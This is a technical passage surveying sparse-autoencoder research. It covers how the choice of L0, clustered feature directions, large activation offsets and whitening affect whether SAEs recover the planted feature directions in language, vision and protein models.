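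A larger test used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE, which had mixed latents, had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the planted directions had 4.88. Minimizing reconstruction error at that L0 therefore favors mixed latents over the planted directions, and a researcher who compared the two SAEs by reconstruction would reject the correct one. An SAE that started training at an L0 of 2 did not fully recover when its L0 was later raised to 11, but one that started at 20 and came down to 11 recovered the features.

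Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when only K latents may fire and some inputs have more than K active features, the planted dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. Their worked example has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and allows one latent per input. Feature 1 fires alone with probability 0.4, and both fire together with probability 0.4. The correct latents give an error of 0.4, and turning the first latent partly towards feature 2 lowers it to 0.154. The error falls to zero if the first latent stays at d_1 and the second becomes (d_1 + d_2)/√2. This solution has the same decoder geometry as absorption.

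The proof implies a pull towards positive mixtures whenever features fire together, even by chance, but the trained SAEs did not mix uncorrelated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say that the pull is negative for anti-correlated features, but their derivation can't give a negative pull because it multiplies two positive strengths. The decoder bias probably explains both discrepancies. The SAE in the proof has no bias, whereas a trained SAE can use its bias to supply the average contribution of features that the limit leaves out. Only departures from that average then affect the latents, and these can be positive or negative.

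Overlap between directions seems to make the problem worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the five planted directions small random overlaps, an L0 of 1.8 damaged the SAE too much for the comparison, so they used 1.9. The pattern of mixing was otherwise the same.

They recommend using the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions to find a suitable L0, since this doesn't require knowing the features. In their main toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200, and the SAEs also did best on classification tasks at roughly that L0. Most public SAEs they examined have an L0 below 100.

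This measure relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular. Suppose instead that a cluster consists of the directions

d_i = √c m + √(1 − c) e_i

where m is a shared direction and all the vectors m, e_1, e_2 and so on are perpendicular to one another. The true directions have pairwise cosines of c. An SAE that learned m and the e_i instead would have pairwise cosines of zero, and could reconstruct each feature with two latents instead of one. The average cosine would then favour the wrong dictionary, with an L0 that is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested random overlaps, with 50 features in 40 dimensions, but not clusters. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

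### Clusters planted on purpose

Isolating the effect of clustering requires changing the angles between feature directions while keeping the firing statistics fixed. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. They planted 20 directions in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parent features, and three of these had three children each. Exactly one parent was active on every input. Each of the three parents with children fired on 20% of inputs, and in 60% of those cases one of its children fired too, so an average of 1.36 features were active per input. Active features had strengths drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25.

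They started from perpendicular directions and mixed a little of each direction into its siblings until each pair of siblings had a chosen cosine. This gave one cluster of 11 parents and three clusters of three children, with every child still perpendicular to the parents. They trained four types of SAE on three million activations each. The table adds the effective dimension D_eff, which follows from the design. The nearest-neighbour cosine ρ_mm equals the sibling cosine.

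| Sibling cosine | D_eff | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Absorption | Absorption in some runs, negative cosines between siblings in others | Exact recovery |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | Absorption, with some sibling cosines partly right | Absorption in some runs, sibling cosines mostly wrong | Exact recovery |
| 0.6 | 6.1 | Sibling cosines partly right, mainly among children | Sibling cosines wrong | Hierarchy mostly right, sibling cosines partly right |
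| 0.9 | 3.2 | Poor, with some similarity among children | Poor | Hierarchy kept, sibling cosines lost |

All the SAEs did poorly at the tightest clustering, but most of the differences between them already existed when the directions were perpendicular. Absorption in the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs therefore came from the hierarchy, not clustering. The matching-pursuit SAE shows the effect of tighter clustering most clearly, since it succeeded up to a cosine of 0.3 and then got worse.

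It must fail at learning the directions, because matching pursuit would decode these data perfectly with the planted dictionary. If a parent and its child are active, the planted direction with the largest inner product always belongs to one of the two, at any sibling cosine below 1. Subtracting its contribution leaves exactly the contribution of the other, which the next step picks. As siblings get closer together, training gains less from telling them apart. Replacing all 11 parent directions with their average would lose 91% of their squared length when they are perpendicular, but only 9% at a cosine of 0.9.

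Matching pursuit succeeded here but recovered random directions poorly in SynthSAEBench, where the task was very different. Costa and colleagues used one latent per feature, no superposition and at most two active features, while the benchmark has four features per latent and 34 active on average. Their comparison between SAE types is also uneven, because matching pursuit kept adding latents until the remaining error was small, while the other SAEs had to meet a target L0 of 1.36.

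The experiment covers only part of the clustering problem. Siblings never fired together, so neighbouring features never added to one another's readings, as they would in clusters such as those of words that often occur together. The sweep also lowered D_eff while raising ρ_mm, so its results can't separate the effect of close neighbours from the effect of crowding the dictionary into fewer dimensions. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, every feature has a corrected reading vector, which isn't true under superposition.

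Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs on vision models, with 25 latents per dimension. They measured crowding with the Babel function, which is the largest possible sum of absolute cosines between one direction and r others. This suits clusters because it adds up several moderate overlaps. Matching-pursuit dictionaries had higher Babel scores than standard SAE dictionaries, but lower scores among latents active on the same input. The amount of clustering in a learned dictionary therefore depends partly on the type of SAE. These results don't show which dictionary is closer to the network's own directions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that matching pursuit overcomes the limits that coherence sets for ordinary SAEs, but its small experiments have the same limitation because they used handwritten digits without planted directions.

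### The geometry each encoder presupposes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, explain such differences by the region of activation space in which a latent fires. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, so these SAEs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. A TopK latent fires where its reading is among the k largest, a region made of pyramid-shaped pieces. TopK can separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of latents for every concept.

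Under superposition, a cluster can include a third direction d_3 midway between d_1 and d_2 in the same plane, with a cosine of c to each. No corrected reading vector exists for d_3, because any vector perpendicular to d_1 and d_2 is also perpendicular to d_3. If strengths again run from 0.5 to 1.5 and only one feature fires at a time, no threshold on a single inner product can separate feature 3's activations from those of the other two unless c is below 1/3. In the earlier case, this limit applied only to the simple reading. Competition between latents can still separate the three features by angle.

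Hindupur and colleagues tested the idea with clouds of points in a plane, each representing one concept. Only concepts with a large average length were linearly separable from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a separable concept but never more than 0.5 on a non-separable one. A latent that fired on all of one cloud and all of two others of equal size would score 0.5. TopK performed moderately on both kinds of concept, although its best latent captured the separable concept well.

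A second test used five concepts in 128 dimensions, each a cloud in its own subspace, with subspace dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK reduced the error on a concept below 20% of that concept's variance only when k exceeded the concept's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted the number of active latents, but at higher L0 some of their latents were active across several concepts.

These are clusters of activations, drawn from Gaussian distributions instead of generated from a planted dictionary. The experiments therefore show what an encoder can separate, but not whether a decoder recovers close feature directions. They also cover only concepts that never occur together, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge.

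Their own design, SpaDE, gives each latent a point in activation space and makes it fire according to the input's distance from that point. The firing values are non-negative and add up to 1. SpaDE had an F1 of 1 on both concepts in the planar test. This result does not carry over directly to planted directions, because SpaDE represents concepts as points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes SAEs that treat concepts as directions, whose reconstructions can extend without limit along a cone, from those that treat concepts as points, whose reconstructions stay within a bounded region. A planted feature with variable strength traces out a line from the origin (or from the offset). A point-based method needs at least two points to cover such a line, one near each end, so its decoder vectors do not correspond one to one with the planted directions even when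 it separates the features perfectly.

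## What do rogue dimensions and a large average activation do to recovery?

A large constant offset can stop an SAE from recovering planted directions, even random ones that would otherwise be easy to learn. An SAE could cancel the offset by setting its decoder bias to the average activation. But if the bias starts at zero, training may take millions of steps to move it there, and until then many latents don't fire.

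### How a few coordinates came to dominate cosine similarity

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between activations for randomly chosen words in three language models. The average would be close to zero if activations pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, so the activations seemed to lie in a narrow cone.

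Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this effect to a few coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions. When they removed the five largest contributors, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model.

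These averages can be converted into outlier severity, γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖. Scale every activation to length one and let A be the average cosine between two random tokens. Then A is the squared length of the mean, and the remaining 1 − A is the total variance, so

γ = √(A / (1 − A))

The table applies this to some of Timkey and van Schijndel's figures.

| Model and layer | Share of the average cosine from one coordinate | Average cosine | γ |
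|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 35% | 0.485 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 0.885 | 2.8 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 0.506 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 0.745 | 1.7 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 0.981 | 7.2 |

A cosine of 0.885 sounds extreme, but the mean activation is then less than three times as long as σ.

A coordinate can dominate cosines because its average is large, because it varies a lot, or both. A large average alone raises all cosines by a similar amount and hardly changes which pairs are most similar, whereas a large variance changes the ranking. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean was not enough to make cosines match human judgments of word similarity, and that they also had to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.

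### Constant offsets and spikes on single tokens

A coordinate can have a large average because it is large on every token or because it is very large on a few. GPT-2's rogue dimensions are at least partly of the second kind, since they respond strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input.

Spikes on a few tokens are common in newer models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed them through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer adds the spikes to the residual stream, and a block near the end cancels them by adding values of opposite sign. The blocks in between change the spiking coordinates 100 to 1,000 times less, so an SAE trained on a middle layer receives the spikes at nearly full size.

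The feed-forward block's output in a spike coordinate is approximately λ(s · h)², where h is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Only tokens whose input lies close to s produce a spike. Because s is almost the same for all spike coordinates, they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single coordinate of the block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, that coordinate averages 8.8 on tokens that spike, while the spikes can reach about 400.

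The affected tokens carry little meaning. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists the first token, punctuation, line breaks and words such as "the" and "of" as the tokens that attract unusually large shares of attention, and these are often the same tokens that spike. The spikes occur at fixed coordinates in each model. *Mind the Spike* (2026), a study of vision-language models, gives coordinate 334 for Gemma-2-2B, and coordinates 788 and 1384 for Llama-3.1-8B.

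Because the proportions barely change, a spike is close to one direction multiplied by a very large number. In the equation that generates synthetic activations, a spike would be a rare feature with a huge coefficient. A single latent could reconstruct it. A value that is large on every token belongs in the offset b instead.

Current models have constant offsets too. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found fixed coordinates that are large on most tokens in all four models they examined: Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In Qwen3-235B, coordinates 1423 and 1806 spike above 1,000 on the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS have constant outliers but no prominent spikes.

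Qiu and colleagues argue that models use these coordinates to control scale. Each layer first divides the residual stream by its root-mean-square value, so one large coordinate shrinks all the others. The model then multiplies the large coordinate by a very small weight (0.006 in one example where the average weight is 1), so the coordinate itself contributes little. Models trained without this normalisation had much smaller outliers but were less stable and less accurate.

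### Why some latents never fire

Simon and colleagues studied how constant offsets affect SAEs. In their setup, the SAE starts with its biases at zero and its encoder vectors drawn at random with length one. A latent's pre-activation, the number that enters the firing rule, is then the inner product of its encoder vector w with the activation a. It splits into two parts:

w · a = w · μ + w · (a − μ)

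The shift w · μ is the same for every input, while the signal w · (a − μ) varies. In the earlier example, one coordinate stays near 1,000 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate has a shift of 10 and a signal with a standard deviation of about 1, so it fires on every input. A latent with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10 and the same spread in its signal, so it never fires.

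The share of latents that never fire follows from the sizes of the shift and the signal. In D dimensions, the inner product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector v is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation ‖v‖/√D, so the shift has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√D across latents. For a typical latent, the signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√D across inputs.

The largest signal that a latent is likely to receive over N inputs is about C standard deviations above zero, where N(1 − Φ(C)) = 1 and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At this C, the expected number of inputs with a larger signal is one. For the 100,000 inputs that Simon and colleagues used to test for dead latents, C = 4.26.

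A latent is then dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√D, because no input is likely to lift its pre-activation above zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shift gives

P(dead) = Φ(−C‖σ‖/‖μ‖) = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension D cancels, and the way the offset is spread across coordinates doesn't matter. One coordinate of 1,000 has the same effect as ten of 316 each.

In a TopK SAE with n latents, a latent also has to be among the k largest. At high γ, the shifts differ between latents by much more than the signals can change, so nearly the same k latents win on every input. A latent must then exceed roughly t_k‖μ‖/√D, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) is the point that a share k/n of a standard normal distribution exceeds. Replacing zero with this threshold gives

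P(dead under TopK) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With 64 active latents out of 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The last column of the table includes the latents in the middle column.

| γ | Negative on every input, Φ(−C/γ) | Never among the top 64, Φ(t_k − C/γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

For example, when γ = 5, C/γ is 0.85 and Φ(−0.85) is about 0.20. When γ = 15, C/γ is 0.28 and Φ(−0.28) is about 0.39. The TopK formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3, because at lower values the signal often changes which latents TopK selects. On AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, 98% of latents were dead before training, which agrees with the table.

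Simon and colleagues compared the formulas with measurements on 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents that were always negative and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k. The researchers scaled each token's activation to a common length before measuring γ, because a few very long activations inflate σ more than μ and hide the offset. An activation's length doesn't affect which latents reach the top k. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, scaling raised γ by a factor of 5.3 in the median layer. Without scaling, layers with a higher γ had fewer dead latents.

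The ReLU formula overestimates the number of dead latents when the signal has heavy tails. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8 standard deviations from zero instead of 4.3. With C = 8, the predicted share at γ = 10 falls from 34% to 21%. This drop is roughly the size of the gap on the worst-fitting layers, where 5 to 15% fewer latents were dead than the formula predicts.

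### Recovery of random directions under an offset

To test recovery, Simon and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 random unit directions in 50 dimensions. Exactly five directions were active on each input, with strengths drawn from a shifted half-normal distribution with a minimum of 0.5. They then added a constant to one coordinate, varying the constant so that γ ranged from about 1 to 50. The SAEs had 100 latents and kept the top five, so their width and L0 both matched the data.

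By my calculation from these settings, the varying part of an activation has a typical length of about 3, so a γ of 40 needs an offset of about 125. At this γ, an SAE with its bias set to the centre of the data reached an MMCS of 0.97, and one with a zero bias reached 0.38. For each planted direction, the best match among 100 random decoder directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35 on average, so the uncentred SAE did hardly better than an untrained one. Centring also cut the reconstruction error about tenfold.

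Both cases had random planted directions and the same firing pattern, so the offset alone caused the drop in recovery. The offset didn't change the best possible loss, since an SAE with b_dec = μ reconstructs the data as well as it would without an offset. Merging in clusters is different because the loss itself can favour mixed latents.

In another test at γ = 40, the SAEs had 8,192 latents and kept 64. With centring, fewer than 6% of latents were dead and MMCS was at least 0.98 across a 100-fold range of learning rates. Without centring, more than 84% were dead at all but the highest learning rate. The high MMCS is weaker evidence of recovery here, because the SAE has 82 latents per planted direction and even a random decoder of this size would score about 0.5. Scaling each activation to a fixed length, another common preprocessing step, did not prevent dead latents and made recovery worse.

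### Why training doesn't correct the offset

Training should eventually move the bias to μ. A dead latent doesn't affect the output, so it gets no gradient and its weights don't update. If its pre-activation is always negative, it can recover only when the bias changes. Simon and colleagues confirmed this by freezing the bias during training, which left these latents permanently dead. Latents that were positive but never reached the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps, with or without a frozen bias, because training lowered the firing values of the winning latents.

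The bias approached μ much more slowly. On synthetic data with γ up to 5, it reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had reached about 90% at γ = 20 but only 50–70% at γ of 30 or more, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

One cause is the size of the inputs. Encoder weights multiply the activation, so a small change to a weight on the large coordinate has a large effect, while the bias is added. The Adam optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 0.0001, a bias coordinate would take more than a million steps to reach 125, even if every step went in the right direction.

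Latents also slow the bias's approach to μ. Those aligned with μ learn to reconstruct it within the first 100,000 steps or so, which removes most of the error that was pushing the bias towards μ. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights, the bias reached about 99% of μ in 120,000 steps at γ = 20. In normal training it reached only 87% after a million. The SAE then uses latents to reconstruct the average activation, so some of its decoder directions may share a component along μ. γ is low in GPT-2's middle layers, so this is a less likely source of the shared axis in that model's SAE decoders.

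The speed of recovery depends on the absolute size of the offset as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have about the same γ, and both started with about 98% of latents dead. But μ has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3 and 83% in ESM3.

Many SAE trainers use AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. AuxK did not speed up the learning of the bias, but it reduced a side effect of the recovery described above. When the winning latents shrink, the top-k threshold falls and other latents can enter, but some active latents drop below zero and die. AuxK prevented most of these new deaths at γ up to 20. At γ of 30 and above, new deaths cancelled nearly all the gains, with or without AuxK.

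### Choosing the centre

Starting the decoder bias at the centre of the activations avoids the problem, because the shift is then zero for every latent. This has the same effect as mean-centring, which subtracts the average from each activation before the SAE encodes it, and adds no computation at run time. In AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Layers where nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, such as those of the genomic model Evo1, also need whitening.

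The arithmetic mean is not always a good centre, because a few tokens with extreme activations can pull it away from the rest. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, though the choice made little difference in 15 of their 19 models. In one layer of ModernBERT-Large, a language model that reads text in both directions, 34.5% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 88.3% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median. Subtracting a mean shifted by a few extreme tokens gives all the other tokens an offset they didn't have before, which is also why spikes need separate treatment from constant offsets.

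Simon and colleagues also tested whether centring gives better latents on real activations, using layer 24 of ESM3 and 187 biological concepts with known labels. They counted a concept as captured if at least one latent detected it with an F1 above 0.7.

| Latents | Concepts captured without centring | Concepts captured with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

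The centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured more concepts than the uncentred one with 8,192. Centring probably helps mainly by keeping latents alive, because a wide SAE with mostly dead latents is effectively narrow, and narrow SAEs tend to merge features. The concept counts don't measure recovery, because the true feature directions in ESM3 are unknown. They also cover only concepts that were at least moderately detectable in earlier work with a related model, ESM2.

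### How much does this matter for language models?

A large average activation probably matters little for the language models used most in SAE experiments. Simon and colleagues found low γ in GPT-2 and Pythia, and centring barely changed their results. With a suitable learning rate, they could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested. So if SAEs on GPT-2 fail to find features, a large average activation doesn't explain it.

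The problem isn't limited to protein and vision models. In one layer of ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead before training. The 454 combinations did not include Gemma, Llama or Qwen models. The constant outliers that Qiu and colleagues found could matter in such models, depending on their size relative to the rest of the activation. If all other coordinates have similar standard deviations, one coordinate must be about γ√D times that standard deviation to produce a given γ. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, it must be 48 times as large for a γ of 1 and 240 times for a γ of 5. An outlier can therefore look very large on a plot and still do little harm. Measuring γ takes only a sample of activations, so researchers can check a layer before they train an SAE on it.

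Most synthetic tests can't reveal the problem. Korznikov and colleagues used no offset, and SynthSAEBench has only a very small one. With a large offset, such a test would mostly compare how SAEs initialise their biases, which varies. According to Simon and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 SAEs started the bias at the average activation, while its later releases omitted this step. A fair comparison of SAE types would need to centre the data for all of them.

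## What happens when directions crowd into part of the space, and does whitening help?

Subtracting the average activation removes a constant offset but doesn't change the feature directions. When those directions crowd towards a few axes, features interfere more than in an even dictionary, and the effective dimension D_eff falls. Whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, can undo crowding that many features share. It hardly changes small, tight clusters, and the evidence on whether it improves SAEs on trained networks is mixed.

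### Effective dimension as shares of squared length

The outer product d_i d_iᵀ of a unit direction with itself is a D × D matrix whose diagonal entries add up to 1. Averaging it over the dictionary gives

M = (1/N) Σ d_i d_iᵀ

The nonzero eigenvalues of M are those of the Gram matrix divided by N. They add up to 1, so each eigenvalue λ_j is the share of the dictionary's total squared length that lies along one axis. The sum of their squares is the mean squared cosine, so

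D_eff = 1 / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_D²)

If m axes hold equal shares and the others hold nothing, D_eff is m. It reaches its upper limit D only when every share is 1/D, which is the isotropic case. Mathematicians call an isotropic dictionary a tight frame. With such a dictionary, any vector x equals (D/N) Σ (d_i · x) d_i, which is the formula for perpendicular unit axes apart from the factor D/N.

### Ninety effective dimensions are not ninety dimensions

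Suppose one axis in a 768-dimensional space holds 10% of the total squared length, and the other 767 axes share the remaining 90% equally. The sum of the squared shares is 0.1² + 0.9²/767, or 0.0111, so D_eff is about 90. This is slightly more crowded than the most uneven GPT-2 layer, where the shared axis of the SAE decoder holds about 7%.

A random dictionary in 90 dimensions has the same D_eff but behaves differently. To compare them, let every direction in the first dictionary lean the same way along the shared axis u:

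d_i = √0.1 u + √0.9 e_i

where the e_i are random unit vectors in the other 767 dimensions. The table assumes 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average, independently and with strength 1. Interference is the standard deviation of what the other features add to one feature's reading.

| | One shared axis, 768 dimensions | Random, 90 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| D_eff | 90 | 90 |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine ρ_mm | 0.23 | 0.42 |
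| Interference when reading along d_i | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Interference after removing the most crowded axis | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Before any correction, the two dictionaries have the same interference, because it depends only on the mean squared cosine. But an encoder for the first dictionary can read along e_i/√0.9, which is perpendicular to the shared axis. This removes the interference from that axis and raises sensitivity to other noise by only 5%. When the features are crowded into 90 dimensions instead, removing one axis leaves 89 that are just as crowded.

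A trained network can make this correction too. Franco and colleagues prove that in their toy model, an attention head trained to respond to a feature with direction x reads along (**D** **D**ᵀ)⁻¹x instead of x. If the dictionary is even apart from a stretch along one axis u, so that **D** **D**ᵀ is proportional to I + c uuᵀ, this removes a fraction c/(1 + c) of x's component along u. At c = 50, near the top of the range they measured in GPT-2's SAEs, it removes 98%. A crowded axis therefore need not stop a network from using its features, though a component may read a feature along a different direction from the one the network writes it along.

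### What whitening does to a planted dictionary

Whitening rotates centred activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Up to a further rotation, which changes no angles, this multiplies the activations by C^(−1/2), where C is their covariance. Each planted direction d_i becomes C^(−1/2) d_i.

If the coefficients are independent with variances v_i, then C = Σ v_i d_i d_iᵀ. Multiplying each new direction by the standard deviation of its coefficient gives

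d̃_i = √v_i C^(−1/2) d_i

and the sum of the outer products d̃_i d̃_iᵀ is C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. Whitening therefore turns any planted dictionary into a tight frame, provided that each direction counts in proportion to the variance of its coefficient.

When there are as many features as dimensions, the matrix of the d̃_i is square, so this property makes its columns perpendicular. For example, two features with directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. If their coefficients are independent with variance 1, the covariance has 200 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so whitening divides the first coordinate by 14.1 and the second by 1.41. The directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular.

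The same map can also do harm by making perpendicular directions nearly opposite. If the activations have 100 times as much variance along the first axis as along the second, it turns the pair (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (0.07, 0.71) and (0.07, −0.71), which have a cosine of −0.98. Something other than the pair's directions must cause this imbalance, such as a third feature along the first axis with 99 times the variance of each of the others, or a correlation of 0.98 between the pair's coefficients.

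After whitening, two feature directions in a plane have a cosine of −r, where r is the correlation between their coefficients, whatever their original angle. More generally, when the directions are linearly independent, the whitened angles depend only on the covariance V of the coefficients, because the inner product of two whitened directions is an entry of V⁻¹. In the earlier hedging experiment, where a second feature fired on a fifth of the first feature's inputs and never without it, whitening would change the cosine between the two perpendicular directions from 0 to about −0.4. In the clustering test by Costa and colleagues, which planted 20 directions in 20 dimensions, whitening would make the data from all four levels of sibling similarity identical up to a rotation.

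When there are more features than dimensions, tight clusters of feature directions can survive whitening. The table shows the effect of whitening on a cluster of features with pairwise cosines of 0.9, where the remaining features are evenly spread and there are 16,384 features in total. All the coefficients are independent and have equal variance.

| Features in the cluster | Pairwise cosine before whitening | Pairwise cosine after whitening |
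|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

The background features contribute a variance of about 21 along every axis, in units of one feature's variance. Ten clustered features add only about 9 along their shared direction, so whitening barely shrinks it. Five hundred add about 450, so whitening shrinks it much more. Whitening can therefore undo crowding along a direction shared by a large part of the dictionary, but it can't separate the features for "beagle" and "poodle" if only a few breeds lie close together.

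*Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013) proposed whitening local regions of the input space separately, which might help with such clusters. It also described whitening's role in autoencoders as important but poorly understood.

### The case for whitening

Whitening is a standard step in classical sparse coding and in independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals on the assumption that their sources are independent. Sarawatula and Klindt argue that researchers should also use it for SAEs, because it makes the loss easier to minimise and aligns sparsity with correct features.

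Sarawatula and Klindt support this with a simulation in a plane. They mixed two sparse sources through a random 2 × 2 matrix to produce 10,000 points, then tried every pair of learned directions on a grid of 1,024 angles each, about a million dictionaries. They scored each dictionary on sparsity, using the inverse of the average sum of absolute coefficients, and on accuracy, using the cosine with the true directions. Without whitening, the sparsest dictionaries were not the most accurate, and the score surface had several local optima and saddle points. With whitening, the two scores peaked in the same places, and the surface around the best solution was a smooth bowl. They call the whitened problem more convex, though sparse coding remains non-convex.

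The algebra above explains much of this result. Whitening makes two independent sources in two dimensions perpendicular, which leaves one rotation to find instead of two unrelated angles. The simulation has no superposition, which makes it the most favourable case for whitening. With 20 features per dimension, whitening guarantees an even frame but not perpendicular directions, so finding them still depends on sparsity. Sarawatula and Klindt leave the analysis of high-dimensional activations to future work.

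Their main experiment used real activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 latents, with and without whitening, on 500 million tokens each. They then averaged the SAEBench scores over models, widths and sparsity levels.

| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
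| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Classification with a single latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective removal of one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The last two scores measure whether deleting 20 latents removes one concept, such as gender in a classifier for professions, without damaging others. Whitening raised the final score of the ReLU SAEs by 372%, but it started so low that they still did worse than TopK SAEs without whitening. The same was true of the spurious correlation score. Neither score changed significantly for TopK. Only single-latent classification improved for both types, by about 7%, and both lost about 5% of their explained variance.

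None of these scores measures recovery. A latent that classifies well might match a feature of the network or mix several features that occur together in the test data.

It is also unclear what whitening changed. According to the description of the method, the SAE output goes through the inverse map before the training loss compares it with the original activation. In that case, a whitened TopK SAE can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary one, with the same reconstruction error, and whitening affects only the path that training takes. But Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the drop in explained variance to their method giving all directions equal importance, which would require a loss in whitened coordinates. That loss has a different minimum, so it would favor different features.

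### Does whitening amplify noise?

The main objection to whitening, which Sarawatula and Klindt raise themselves, is that some low-variance directions may contain only noise, and whitening makes an SAE use latents on them. If one axis has 1,000 times the variance of another, whitening enlarges the low-variance axis about 32-fold relative to the other.

Errors in estimating the covariance add to the problem. For Gemma-2-2B, Sarawatula and Klindt estimated it from 32,768 activations in 2,304 dimensions. Even if the true variance were equal in every direction and the samples independent, the estimated variances would range from about 0.54 to 1.60 times the true value. Whitening would then overweight the directions whose variance was underestimated.

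Delisle and Tan (2026) report a partial replication in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied activations in which spikes on a few tokens put most of the variance on one axis. They compared whitening with a simpler method they call bypass, which removes the component along the main axis, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back to the output. The comparison used TopK SAEs, with 64 coefficients per token for every method in the table. Content error is the share of the variance outside the main axis that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

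| Model | Variance on the main axis | Content error, standard | Content error, bypass | Content error, whitened | Total error, whitened ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 1.13 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 1.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 32.3% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 2.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 19.8% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 1.12 |

Whitening helped greatly on Qwen, made almost no difference on two models and hurt slightly on Gemma. Total error rose on all four models. On Qwen, about three quarters of the whitened SAE's total error lies along the main axis. That axis has so much variance that failing to reconstruct 0.07% of it adds more error than all the other directions combined. Total error is a poor guide on these models, since the standard SAE for Qwen explained 99.96% of the variance while missing about a third of the content.

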